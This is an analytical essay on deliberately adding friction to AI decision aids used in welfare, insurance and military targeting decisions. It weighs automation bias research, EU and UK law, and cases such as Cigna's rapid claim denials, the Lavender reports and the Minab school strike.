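# Deliberately Added Friction in AI Tools for Consequential Decisions About People

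## What added friction is and which decisions it is meant for

A caseworker in a benefits office opens a claim for housing support, with forty more claims waiting. A machine-learning model has compared the claim with thousands of earlier ones, and a red flag at the top of the screen reads "high risk". The caseworker can accept the flag with one click, and the office then suspends the payment and passes the claim to its investigators. To dismiss the flag, the caseworker has to read the file and come to a different view.

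The caseworker is the reviewer, the person who sees the AI's output and makes or approves the decision. The claimant is the affected person. The model is a decision aid, which gives the reviewer a score, flag or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists healthcare, criminal justice, hiring, welfare eligibility, immigration and credit as high-risk settings where such models now assist people who decide about other people. Where software decides alone, there is no reviewer to slow down, and the question of friction does not arise in the same way.

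Added friction is effort, delay or an extra step that someone deliberately puts into a decision process to change how the reviewer decides. It reverses designers' long-standing practice of taking effort out of software. In the benefits office, it would make clicking "accept" a little harder.

### The forms it takes

Delay is the simplest form of friction and is meant to prevent hasty decisions. A cooling-off period is a required wait before a reviewer can decide or before the decision takes effect, or a time in which someone can still reverse it. For example, the office might hold every suspension until the next morning and let the caseworker withdraw it before then.

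Justification prompts and cognitive forcing are both meant to counter inattention. A justification prompt requires the caseworker to write down why the claim looks suspicious before the system will complete the suspension. Cognitive forcing makes the caseworker think before accepting advice, for instance by hiding the flag until they have read the file and entered a first opinion.

A two-person rule is meant to catch one person's mistakes. A colleague also has to check or approve the suspension before the office acts on it, in the hope that two people will seldom miss the same thing.

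Vivid information about the affected person is meant to reduce the decision-maker's emotional distance. The screen might show the claimant's name, a photograph and a few sentences on what happens to the household if the rent goes unpaid. The idea draws on the identifiable victim effect, the reported tendency to help a specific, known person more than an anonymous or statistical one. Reading a few sentences takes only seconds, so this form fits the category a little less neatly than the others. It still counts as friction because it gives the decision-maker more to take in before clicking and is added deliberately to change the decision.

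*Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (Chen and Schmidt, 2024) proposes a model that includes several of these ideas but sorts friction by its effect on behaviour. Waiting periods and added oversight help people keep to goals they already have, dialog boxes that prompt reflection interrupt automatic behaviour, and stories about individuals move people to act when general data do not. The paper illustrates these categories but reports no experiment, so it cannot show that any of this works. Many of its examples also come from consumer life, such as the pause that one-click shopping removes. A shopper who has to wait a day before buying may be annoyed, but keeps any money saved. Friction in casework takes up the caseworker's time, while any benefit goes mostly to the claimant. Caseworkers therefore have less reason to put up with it, so results from consumer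 settings need care when applied to their work.

Added friction has a stated purpose and is placed at the moment when the reviewer makes up their mind. Because the purpose is stated, someone can test whether a step serves it and remove the step if it does not. Benefits offices already have plenty of other friction. Log-ins are slow, forms require the same address twice, and a backlog can hold a claim for weeks. None of this was designed to shape how the reviewer thinks, and claimants bear much of the burden. A claimant waiting for rent money may still feel no difference between a planned delay and an unplanned one.

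### Automation bias and how to measure it

Most proposals for added friction respond to concern about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers documented this bias in aviation long before large language models existed, and later studied it in medicine, the military, personnel selection and public administration (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). They often explain it as missing or misplaced attention. Laux and Ruschemeier add that technical, psychological, social and normative factors can all contribute and affect one another, which makes the bias hard to combat. Sargeant and colleagues note that people also make the opposite error of ignoring good advice.

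Frequent agreement with the machine's advice doesn't prove bias, because a caseworker who accepts 95 flags out of 100 may simply have a good tool. Researchers therefore measure overreliance as the share of cases with wrong advice in which people followed it anyway. This measures only results, so it also includes reviewers who studied the file carefully and still reached the wrong conclusion.

Reducing overreliance is a poor goal on its own, because a caseworker who rejected all of the AI's advice would eliminate overreliance but make many bad decisions. An override is any decision that departs from the AI's recommendation, and it is wrongful if the recommendation was right. Overall accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. Time per case also matters because it determines throughput, the number of cases an office can decide in a given period.

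The invented figures below show how these measures can diverge. The caseworker decides whether to pay or suspend each of 100 claims. The model's advice is right on 80 of them and wrong on 20.

| | Without friction | With friction |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 76 | 70 |
| Right advice overridden: wrongful override (of 80) | 4 (5%) | 10 (12.5%) |
| Wrong advice accepted: overreliance (of 20) | 12 (60%) | 6 (30%) |
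| Wrong advice overridden (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| **Correct decisions (of 100)** | **84** | **84** |
| Time per case | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |

Friction halves overreliance, preventing six mistakes, but it also makes the caseworker more suspicious of the model and leads them to reject six more pieces of good advice. The office therefore gets 84 decisions right in both columns, but spends 500 minutes instead of 300. Researchers who measured only overreliance would count this as a success.

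The arithmetic holds in general. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the advice is right, *o* the rate of overreliance and *w* the rate of wrongful override. Then:

overall accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

When a model is right 80% of the time, each percentage-point increase in wrongful overrides cancels out a four-point reduction in overreliance. When it is right 95% of the time, the same increase cancels out a nineteen-point reduction. Friction that makes people distrust all of a model's advice is therefore harder to justify as the model becomes more accurate.

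Errors that count equally toward accuracy can do different amounts of harm. Few people would weigh suspending an honest claimant's rent money the same as paying a claim that deserved a closer look. An office could reasonably accept a friction step that left total accuracy unchanged if the step moved mistakes away from the people least able to bear them. The office would need to know which kind of error increased and which decreased, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show that.

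All of these measures except time need a known right answer, which many real decisions lack. Sargeant and colleagues observe that in lending and in predictions of reoffending, the model forecasts something that has not happened yet and may never happen. An applicant whom a bank turns down gets no chance to show that they would have repaid. Laux and Ruschemeier see the same obstacle in law, since it is hard to prove that automation bias distorted a decision when nobody can establish what the unbiased decision would have been. Experiments avoid this problem by using cases whose answers the researchers already know, which gives clear results but makes the experiments somewhat less realistic.

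### What the law asks of reviewers

Under European and British law, caseworkers are already expected to do more than click to approve an AI tool's output. The law mostly leaves open how an organisation should achieve this, and added friction is one possible way.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a general requirement for human oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures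 for the deployer (the organisation that uses it). The only specific form of friction the article prescribes is a check by two people on matches from remote biometric identification.

Laux and Ruschemeier find the reference to automation bias surprising. It is the only psychological bias in the Act and, to their knowledge, the first cognitive bias that any EU law explicitly mentions. They also think the duty is misplaced, because the provider has to make awareness possible but the bias arises among the deployer's staff. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence, but the duty concerning automation bias does not extend to deployers. The criticism seems fair, since a paragraph in the user manual could arguably satisfy the wording about awareness without changing what a caseworker with forty claims left does. Laux and Ruschemeier want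 the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, and want both providers and deployers to be held accountable for it.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, they were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. EU legislators postponed them less than a month before that date. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product law, such as medical devices. According to the recitals, legislators postponed the duties because technical standards and national supervisory structures were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than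 expected.

Systems already in use before those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. But systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Annex III also covers tools that authorities use to assess eligibility for public benefits. If the caseworker's office installs its model in 2026 and nobody redesigns it, Article 14 may not apply to that red flag for almost four years.

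An older rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), does apply. Since May 2018 it has given people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The European Commission proposed changes to it in November 2025 as part of a wider package, the Digital Omnibus. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, reported that the first compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop these changes. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council settled its negotiating position on the package in October 2026, but talks could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed its own. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the two agree.

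The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in effect since 5 February 2026. The lawyer Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

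*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft interpretation by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out five criteria for human involvement. The human should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, have the discretion and authority to alter it, be trained to understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. This applies to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the cases nobody checks have had no human involvement. The involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision, so a cooling-off period that starts after the claimant has lost a payment would come too late to count.

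By these criteria, a caseworker who accepts flags unread is probably not meaningfully involved, and suspending a benefit is clearly a significant decision. The suspension would not be unlawful for that reason alone, but the office would have to tell the claimant about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter conditions would apply if the model used sensitive data such as health records, as a model for disability benefits well might. In separate audit material, the ICO's *Human review* lists automation bias as a cause of review that is not meaningful, so automation bias can affect which legal rules apply to a case.

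The guidance went out for consultation in March 2026. According to the law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, the final version was expected later in the year, ahead of a statutory code of practice. It is doubtful how far British organisations already meet the standard, since the ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (May 2026) refers to evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

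## The case for slowing decisions down

People who favour added friction usually begin by objecting that designers treat effort as a defect, so a tool for refusing housing support can end up as easy to use as an online shop. In *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018), law professor Paul Ohm and computer scientist Jonathan Frankle collected examples of systems that engineers had deliberately slowed because the efficient version damaged something people cared about. The stock exchange IEX, for instance, sends orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. That is enough to stop the fastest traders from profiting by getting prices a moment before everyone else. But the cable delays trading programs, and a human reviewer who is slowed down can get bored, look away or find a shortcut.

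In *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, an interview published by Speculative Friction, the law professor Brett Frischmann makes the general case for slowing decisions down. Frischmann values delay only for what people can do with it, such as thinking for themselves or noticing another option. Like speed bumps, which towns put on some residential streets but not on highways, delays belong only in some places and shouldn't be too frequent. With Susan Benesch of Harvard, Frischmann has also explored whether the law could require delays in digital products, much as it already regulates the time, place and manner of speech without regulating its content. That analogy suits social media better than casework, since a benefits office has no free speech to protect and the state already tells its officials how to decide.

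### Designs that make the reviewer work

Federico Cabitza and Chiara Natali, at the University of Milano-Bicocca, have turned the idea into designs for decision aids, mostly in medicine. They call the approach "frictional AI", and in some earlier work they used the term "programmed inefficiencies". Natali (2023), in *Per Aspera ad Astra, or Flourishing via Friction*, describes four designs. In the benefits office, a "cautious" tool would list several possible assessments of a claim, with the probability that the right one is among them, or none if the case was too unclear. A "comparative" tool would show the past claims most like this one and leave the conclusion to the caseworker. A "judicial" tool would present arguments both for paying and for suspending. An "adjunct" tool would use cognitive forcing, for example by making the caseworker wait for its opinion.

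Natali attributes overreliance to how designers build and deploy tools rather than to users' mental weaknesses. Natali's early evidence was weak. In a radiology study by the same laboratory, doctors judged each case before seeing the three most similar past cases. They found the tool useful, but their accuracy rose by about 2%, which could easily have been chance.

A more radical proposal is to remove some of the automation. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers often automate a decision they only meant to support. Once a tool analyses the case and proposes an answer, the person becomes its supervisor. Asking for the person's opinion first may make them more alert, but they still have to make sense of the tool's answer afterwards. A tool could instead question the caseworker about their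 reasoning and recommend nothing.

Friction can also come while developers are building the tool. Chen and Schmidt, who proposed the "positive friction" model, contrast two measures at the social network X. A prompt to read an article before sharing it affects only the person about to share it, whereas a public competition to find bias in X's image-cropping algorithm exposed faults that developers could fix for everyone.

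These measures can be hard to run in a busy organisation. La Rosa and Beretta support the approach in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, but point out that most research has involved one person and one AI system under controlled conditions. They warn that making people wait or decide first may backfire when time is short, and that too much friction causes frustration and then habituation. For example, a caseworker who sees the same prompt forty times a day may soon stop reading it.

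### Errors, skill and responsibility

The most familiar argument for friction is that it catches errors. A caseworker often has information the model lacks, such as a letter explaining a gap in a claimant's income, but never uses it if they accept the model's flag at once. An extra step that gets them to read the letter will stop some wrong flags from becoming wrong decisions. The step only helps if reviewers are right often enough when they disagree with the model, which experiments on cognitive forcing try to measure. The argument also weakens as models improve.

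Friction might also preserve the reviewer's skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare failure that needs a person. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They summarize the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans and actions faster than its supervisor can review them, and the supervisor gets tired and begins to approve them out of habit. If developers then train the system on those approvals, they reward output that is easy to approve without careful review.

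Mitchell and colleagues propose what they call strategic friction. Reviewers would record their own decision before seeing the AI agent's, or choose whether to see its output at all. They would answer prompts such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at high-stakes moments, and explicitly verify any step with serious consequences. The paper also recommends breaks, planted errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention, and regular practice without AI, which probably protects skill more directly than any prompt could.

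The evidence for skill loss is suggestive, but much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from programmers' accounts of their own work and from studies of tasks such as essay writing. A caseworker looking at one red flag also has far less to keep track of than someone supervising an agent. The loss of practice still seems likely to carry over, because the caseworker and the supervisor both stop forming their own judgements. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act. That reply is weaker for a tool that only gives a score. If reviewers do lose skill, though, friction could be worthwhile even if it improved no decisions this year, because it would keep them able to catch failures later.

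Supporters of friction also want the person responsible for each decision to have actually judged the case. When an official signs a refusal, the claimant can normally assume that the official weighed the claim and could explain the result. A caseworker who merely clicked "accept" on an AI tool's recommendation can't explain it. The office can still correct a mistake or pay compensation, so this argument matters most to people who think that a particular person should have to stand behind the decision. But if caseworkers must write reasons but lack the time or authority to change anything, friction only makes them easier to blame for a system they do not control, a problem scholars call the moral crumple zone.

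### What the affected person is owed

If the office's model were right about every claim, there would be no overreliance to reduce and little reason to keep caseworkers in practice at catching its mistakes. A claimant whose payment stopped could still object that nobody had looked at their case. On this view, an official making a serious decision about someone owes them individual consideration, even if it would not change the outcome.

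In *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered when prisoners seeking release or a move to an open prison should get an oral hearing. It held that a prisoner's chance of success does not settle whether fairness requires one. Hearings can improve decisions, and they also show respect for people whose rights are at stake.

Claimants can reasonably want a decision that is both accurate and carefully considered. A sceptic might answer that they are owed a correct decision, quickly, with a way to appeal. Most people would rather have a correct automatic payment than a carefully considered mistake, but that doesn't show that consideration is worth nothing. I find the burden on other claimants a harder objection.

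 Time spent considering one claim is time that forty other people spend waiting.

A forced pause gives a caseworker time to consider a claimant individually but doesn't ensure that they do. Considering someone's case means having the facts about them at hand, paying attention to those facts and being willing to let them change the decision. If the office disables the "accept" button for thirty seconds, a caseworker can read the file, but they can also look at their phone and not consider the claimant at all. Requiring caseworkers to write reasons, or to decide before they see the flag, comes closer because both call for engaging with the file, though a caseworker can do either as a formality. If consideration includes being heard, the claimant also needs a chance to speak, which no change to the caseworker's screen provides.

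### Moral distance

Some of friction's supporters also worry that screens and scores can weaken a reviewer's sense of moral responsibility. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, argues that an interface can act as a "moral buffer", putting psychological distance between people and the consequences of their actions. The person affected appears only as a symbol or a number. The computer's recommendation also carries some authority, so the user can feel that the machine made the choice.

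Cummings draws on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. When the victim was in another room, 65% of participants continued to the highest voltage, compared with 30% when they had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate. These results make it plausible that distance matters, but they do not show that a risk score makes a caseworker care less than a paper form would, because Milgram varied physical closeness and a human gave the orders. Some distance is also useful, since we expect judges and doctors not to let sympathy decide everything. If moral distance is the problem, a delay does little about it, because the caseworker still sees the claimant as a number afterward.

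### Cigna's one-second denials

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared diagnoses with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for them, and flagged mismatches. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, complained that the decision to deny payment for his $350 blood test came from "someone with no knowledge of me". Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that the test had been justified.

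The figures for the speed and number of denials come from Cigna's internal documents. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that its PxDx system speeds up payment and does not stop anyone from getting care, because the reviews take place after treatment. In a court filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx matches claims against a list, which is much simpler than a machine-learning model, so the case is evidence about hurried approval of software output more than about AI.

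Patients sued, and the court has not yet decided whether Cigna broke the law. In spring 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed, citing Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care was needed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The judge dismissed the claims for improperly denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to the *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp Joint Stipulation* (2026).

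Friction would have addressed the reported cause if it had made doctors open the file. In the usual process, a nurse and then a doctor reviewed a claim before the insurer refused it. This could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay many small claims until PxDx made refusing them cheap. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Requiring a review of each file would have made many of these refusals cost more than they saved, while a timer on the sign-off button would have changed little. But Cigna had a financial reason to avoid reviews, and rules in many states already required doctors to review such claims, so any added step would have needed enforcement. Patients instead had to appeal to get a proper review, and Cigna expected only 5% of them to do so.

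### Twenty-second checks in Gaza

*'Lavender'*, an April 2024 report by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, said that the Israeli military had used an AI system to mark suspected militants in Gaza for possible assassination. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the officers, the military knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held throughout, the system wrongly marked as many as 3,700 people.

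The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous testimony and describes one officer's practice, not a measured average.

If the officers' account is accurate, friction fits this case better than the other two, because the hurried check was part of the reported problem. A reviewer who had to set out the evidence for a target's identity might have caught some of the errors, though another twenty seconds of checking that the target was a man would not have helped much. The officers also said that commanders had permitted strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each low-ranking militant, a policy that better identity checks would not have changed.

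### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike destroyed a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026). US officials have told reporters that American forces were responsible. But the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026), so accounts of the cause depend on leaks and outside research.

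Those accounts largely agree that the targeting data were out of date. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the school a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, which ran the war, according to The New York Times (2026). An analyst had recognised the building as a school years earlier, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

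The role of AI is more contested. The US military used Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information, according to US officials cited in American media and relayed by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*, 2026). Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others who blame the people who compiled the target lists. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with US strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021. The 2015 strike, which killed at least 42 people at a medical facility, predates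 Project Maven.

These explanations are compatible. People failed to correct the label, and trust in Maven may have made others less likely to question it. Defense One (2026) argues that Maven also lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. The 1,000 strikes average one every 86 seconds, but that figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target, since many people worked in parallel and the base had probably been on a target list for years. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers would normally have checked the targets again in the day or two before the strike.

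A pause alone would probably not have saved the school, because reviewers would have spent it looking at the same wrong label. Requiring them to compare the label with current satellite images might have saved it, since commercial images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Software could also check the age of the data and search unconnected databases without slowing reviewers down. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes AI as the intended remedy for such gaps. The Pentagon also keeps lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that its forces should not strike. Wes Bryant, who used to work in its civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that staff cuts had stopped the office's work on updating them.

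## The case for keeping decisions fast

Most arguments for friction assume that a reviewer who thinks harder about a case will decide it better. Psychologists have had reason to doubt this since 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts and forms an impression, sometimes after discussing the case with colleagues. In the mechanical method, someone enters the facts into a formula and accepts the result.

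### Formulas and experts

Formulas usually predict at least as well as human judgment. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl concluded from 136 comparisons that the mechanical method was "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. The advantage is fairly small, though. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis from 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues found formulas about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a review of 67 mental health studies, also found them only "somewhat" more accurate. When the two methods are equally accurate, an office with a backlog would still have reason to choose the quicker one.

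In *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023), the law professor Cass Sunstein describes a newer comparison. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues built an algorithm to predict which US defendants would miss court or commit a crime if released before trial. It used the same data that judges had at the bail hearing, such as the defendant's record and current charge. The researchers estimated that using it in place of the judges could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to return to court.

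Sunstein's explanation is that judges give too much weight to the current charge, so they treat dangerous defendants as safe when the charge is minor and safe defendants as dangerous when it is serious. A pause would not obviously correct this. Jessica Hullman, who studies how people make decisions with data, points out that interrupting people helps when they were not paying attention. It is harder to help people who reason deliberately from mistaken beliefs. A judge who is convinced that a serious charge means a dangerous defendant could spend another ten minutes on the file and become more certain of it.

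The bail figures are partly guesswork, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. The study also compared judges working alone with an algorithm working alone. A reviewer who is made to slow down has both the case file and the algorithm's advice, and might do better than either. Sunstein adds that algorithms are rarely better by a wide margin, and that they predict well across large populations but not with certainty for any one person. Today's models are far more powerful than the formulas Meehl studied, but they cannot use information that nobody has recorded.

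Meehl saw that missing information could justify an exception. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. A letter explaining a gap in a claimant's income could justify an exception in the same way. Opponents of friction reply that reviewers who look for exceptions will find too many. Only evidence on real overrides can settle this dispute.

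### Noise

Even good reviewers can judge the same case differently, and this unwanted variation is called noise. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues describe a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a financial firm. The offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines but returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor.

To measure noise, researchers give the same case to several people and compare their answers in pairs. As Collins explains, they divide the difference between two answers by their average, so prices of $200 and $400 give a noise score of about 67%. They average the scores across all pairs. Nobody has to know the right price, which makes noise easier to measure than accuracy. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference at one insurance company was 55% between underwriters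 pricing the same policy and 43% between adjusters assessing the same claim. When researchers asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected among experts, the median answer was 10%.

A caseworker either pays a claim or suspends it, so noise in these decisions can be measured by how often two caseworkers disagree. If 70% of the office's caseworkers would suspend a particular claim, two picked at random will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Whether the claimant keeps the rent money then depends partly on which caseworker gets the file. The model gives the same flag for the same facts, so a caseworker who always follows it adds no variation. Sunstein argues in *Governing by Algorithm* (2022) that removing noise in this way prevents unequal treatment as well as error. If the office makes caseworkers form their own opinion before seeing the flag, some of the variation returns.

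This is a good argument against friction that invites open-ended judgement, but a weaker one against a step that makes every caseworker check the same thing, such as the date of the income data, because that check could make their decisions more consistent. Consistency also has limited value by itself, since a model could wrongly flag every seasonal worker and still be consistent.

### Effort for officials and effort for claimants

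The second objection is about who bears the burden of the extra care. The economist Richard Thaler popularised the word "sludge" for the friction people meet when they try to get something done, such as claiming a benefit or cancelling a subscription. Sunstein (2019), in *Sludge and Ordeals*, reports that Americans spent 9.78 billion hours on federal paperwork in 2015, worth about $196 billion at $20 an hour. Even small steps can put off many people. When researchers asked parents whether they wanted text messages about their children's progress at school, about 1% signed up. A simpler process raised this to 8%, and automatic enrolment to 96%.

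Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who study public policy, call such friction "administrative burden" and describe three kinds. People have to learn what a programme offers and requires, they have to complete the forms, and they may feel frustrated or ashamed while doing so. Sunstein adds that these burdens often fall hardest on people who are poor, disabled or old, whom many programmes are meant to help. Politicians can also use the burdens deliberately to make policy when they fail to change the law, according to the journalist Kalena Thomhave's summary of Herd and Moynihan's book.

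A justification prompt on a caseworker's screen puts the effort on a paid official rather than on the claimant. *Frictions on Both sides of the Counter* observes that studies of administrative burden have focused less on the officials who enforce the rules. The prompt can still burden claimants, however. At the invented speeds in the earlier table, forty claims take three hours and twenty minutes with friction instead of two hours. Unless the office hires more staff, the last claimant in the queue waits an extra hour and twenty minutes. A caseworker who has to write a reason may also ask the claimant for another document to support it.

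The harm a delay causes depends on whether people receive money while they wait. Friction before a suspension can protect a claimant who already receives rent money, and the claimant loses nothing if the payments continue while the caseworker considers a red flag. The same step before a first payment can put a new applicant in debt, because they may have nothing to live on until the decision is made.

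Sunstein accepts some sludge. He writes that cooling-off periods "can be a blessing" when someone is about to marry, divorce or buy a gun in haste. The person who waits in those cases is usually the one making the decision, whereas a caseworker's pause makes somebody else wait. Officials can also use talk of reflection to hide another purpose. US states have required counselling, repeat visits and waiting periods before an abortion, which some people defend as protection against regret and others see as an attempt to stop women from exercising a right. Sunstein cites a study that found such burdens raised the cost of an abortion by 19% and reduced the number by 13% to 15%. Those figures don't show how many women changed their minds and how many gave up. A benefits office that slowed its approvals would face the same question about claimants who dropped out.

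Fast decisions can also create sludge, by leaving the affected person to correct the mistakes. In Australia's Robodebt scandal and the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, authorities flagged, investigated and penalised thousands of people who had never intended fraud (Ranchordas 2024). A right to appeal offers less protection than it seems. In an experiment Sunstein describes, people thought they had about an 80% chance of sending in a form to claim money within 30 days, but only 31% did so. Claimants who are ill or short of time may be no better at completing an appeal, and Cigna expected only one patient in twenty to appeal at all. Anyone who opposes friction because it creates sludge should therefore count the time people spend correcting hasty decisions as well as the time they spend waiting for careful ones.

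### Empathy and partiality

In *Against Empathy*, the psychologist Paul Bloom (2016) objects to the idea that feeling for someone leads to fairer treatment. He defines empathy as feeling what another person seems to feel. He accepts that officials and doctors should understand people and care about them, but thinks this doesn't require sharing their pain. He compares empathy to a spotlight. People help whoever is in it, but they tend to point it at those who are attractive or similar to themselves, and what they feel does not grow with the number of people in need.

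Bloom cites an experiment by Daniel Batson in which participants read about Sheri Summers, a dying child low on the waiting list for a treatment that would ease her pain. They could move her up, but only ahead of children who had waited longer and needed it more. One-third of participants told to stay objective moved her up, compared with three-quarters of those told to imagine her feelings, according to the World Economic Forum's *Baby seals, vaccine refuseniks and the trouble with empathy* (2016). Batson concluded that empathy had overridden the participants' sense of fairness.

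The result carries over most directly to decisions about scarce things, such as places in social housing. It applies less directly to paying claims, because paying one eligible claimant does not normally push another off a list. But a caseworker who has just read a moving story may still spend twenty minutes on that claim and only two on the next. A caseworker could also turn hostile if the vivid details were unflattering, or if the story was about a victim of fraud. Bloom warns that empathy for victims can make people more willing to punish. In one of Bloom's experiments, participants with more empathy favoured a more aggressive response to an imaginary atrocity.

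Photographs seem especially risky. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan found that judges' bail decisions varied with defendants' mugshots, even after the researchers accounted for race, skin colour and other demographics. Sunstein reports on the Blog of the APA that judges were more likely to release people who looked well-groomed or had wider, puffier faces. An office that added claimants' photographs to make caseworkers more humane might end up favouring people who look better in them.

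The best reply to Bloom is that some vivid details are relevant facts. If a claimant missed a deadline while in intensive care, the hospital stay should affect the office's decision, but the model may have a record only of the missed deadline. Sofia Ranchordás, who studies administrative law, wants officials to forgive and help people in exceptional circumstances. A review of her work in the online journal Jotwell gives severe illness and extreme poverty as examples. Officials also have to treat people consistently, and Beck and Ranchordás describe balancing consistency with leniency as a long-standing difficulty in administrative law.

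Bloom could accept most of this, since a reviewer can know about the hospital stay without sharing the claimant's pain. One way to separate relevant facts from details that only attract sympathy is to ask whether a detail would still count if the claimant were rude and unattractive. The hospital stay would, but a photograph or a touching phrase would not. The office could then ask every claimant about illness and other relevant circumstances, and show the answers in the same plain form. People who are better at explaining their troubles would still have some advantage, but leaving the questions out would hurt anyone whose troubles are missing from the data.

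Coglianese, in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, argues that responsible automation fits most existing principles of administrative law, but that people will still need chances to talk to a human and have their difficulties acknowledged. A benefits office could provide those chances outside the decision itself, through a helpline or an interview, without slowing staff down each time they accept an AI tool's recommendation.

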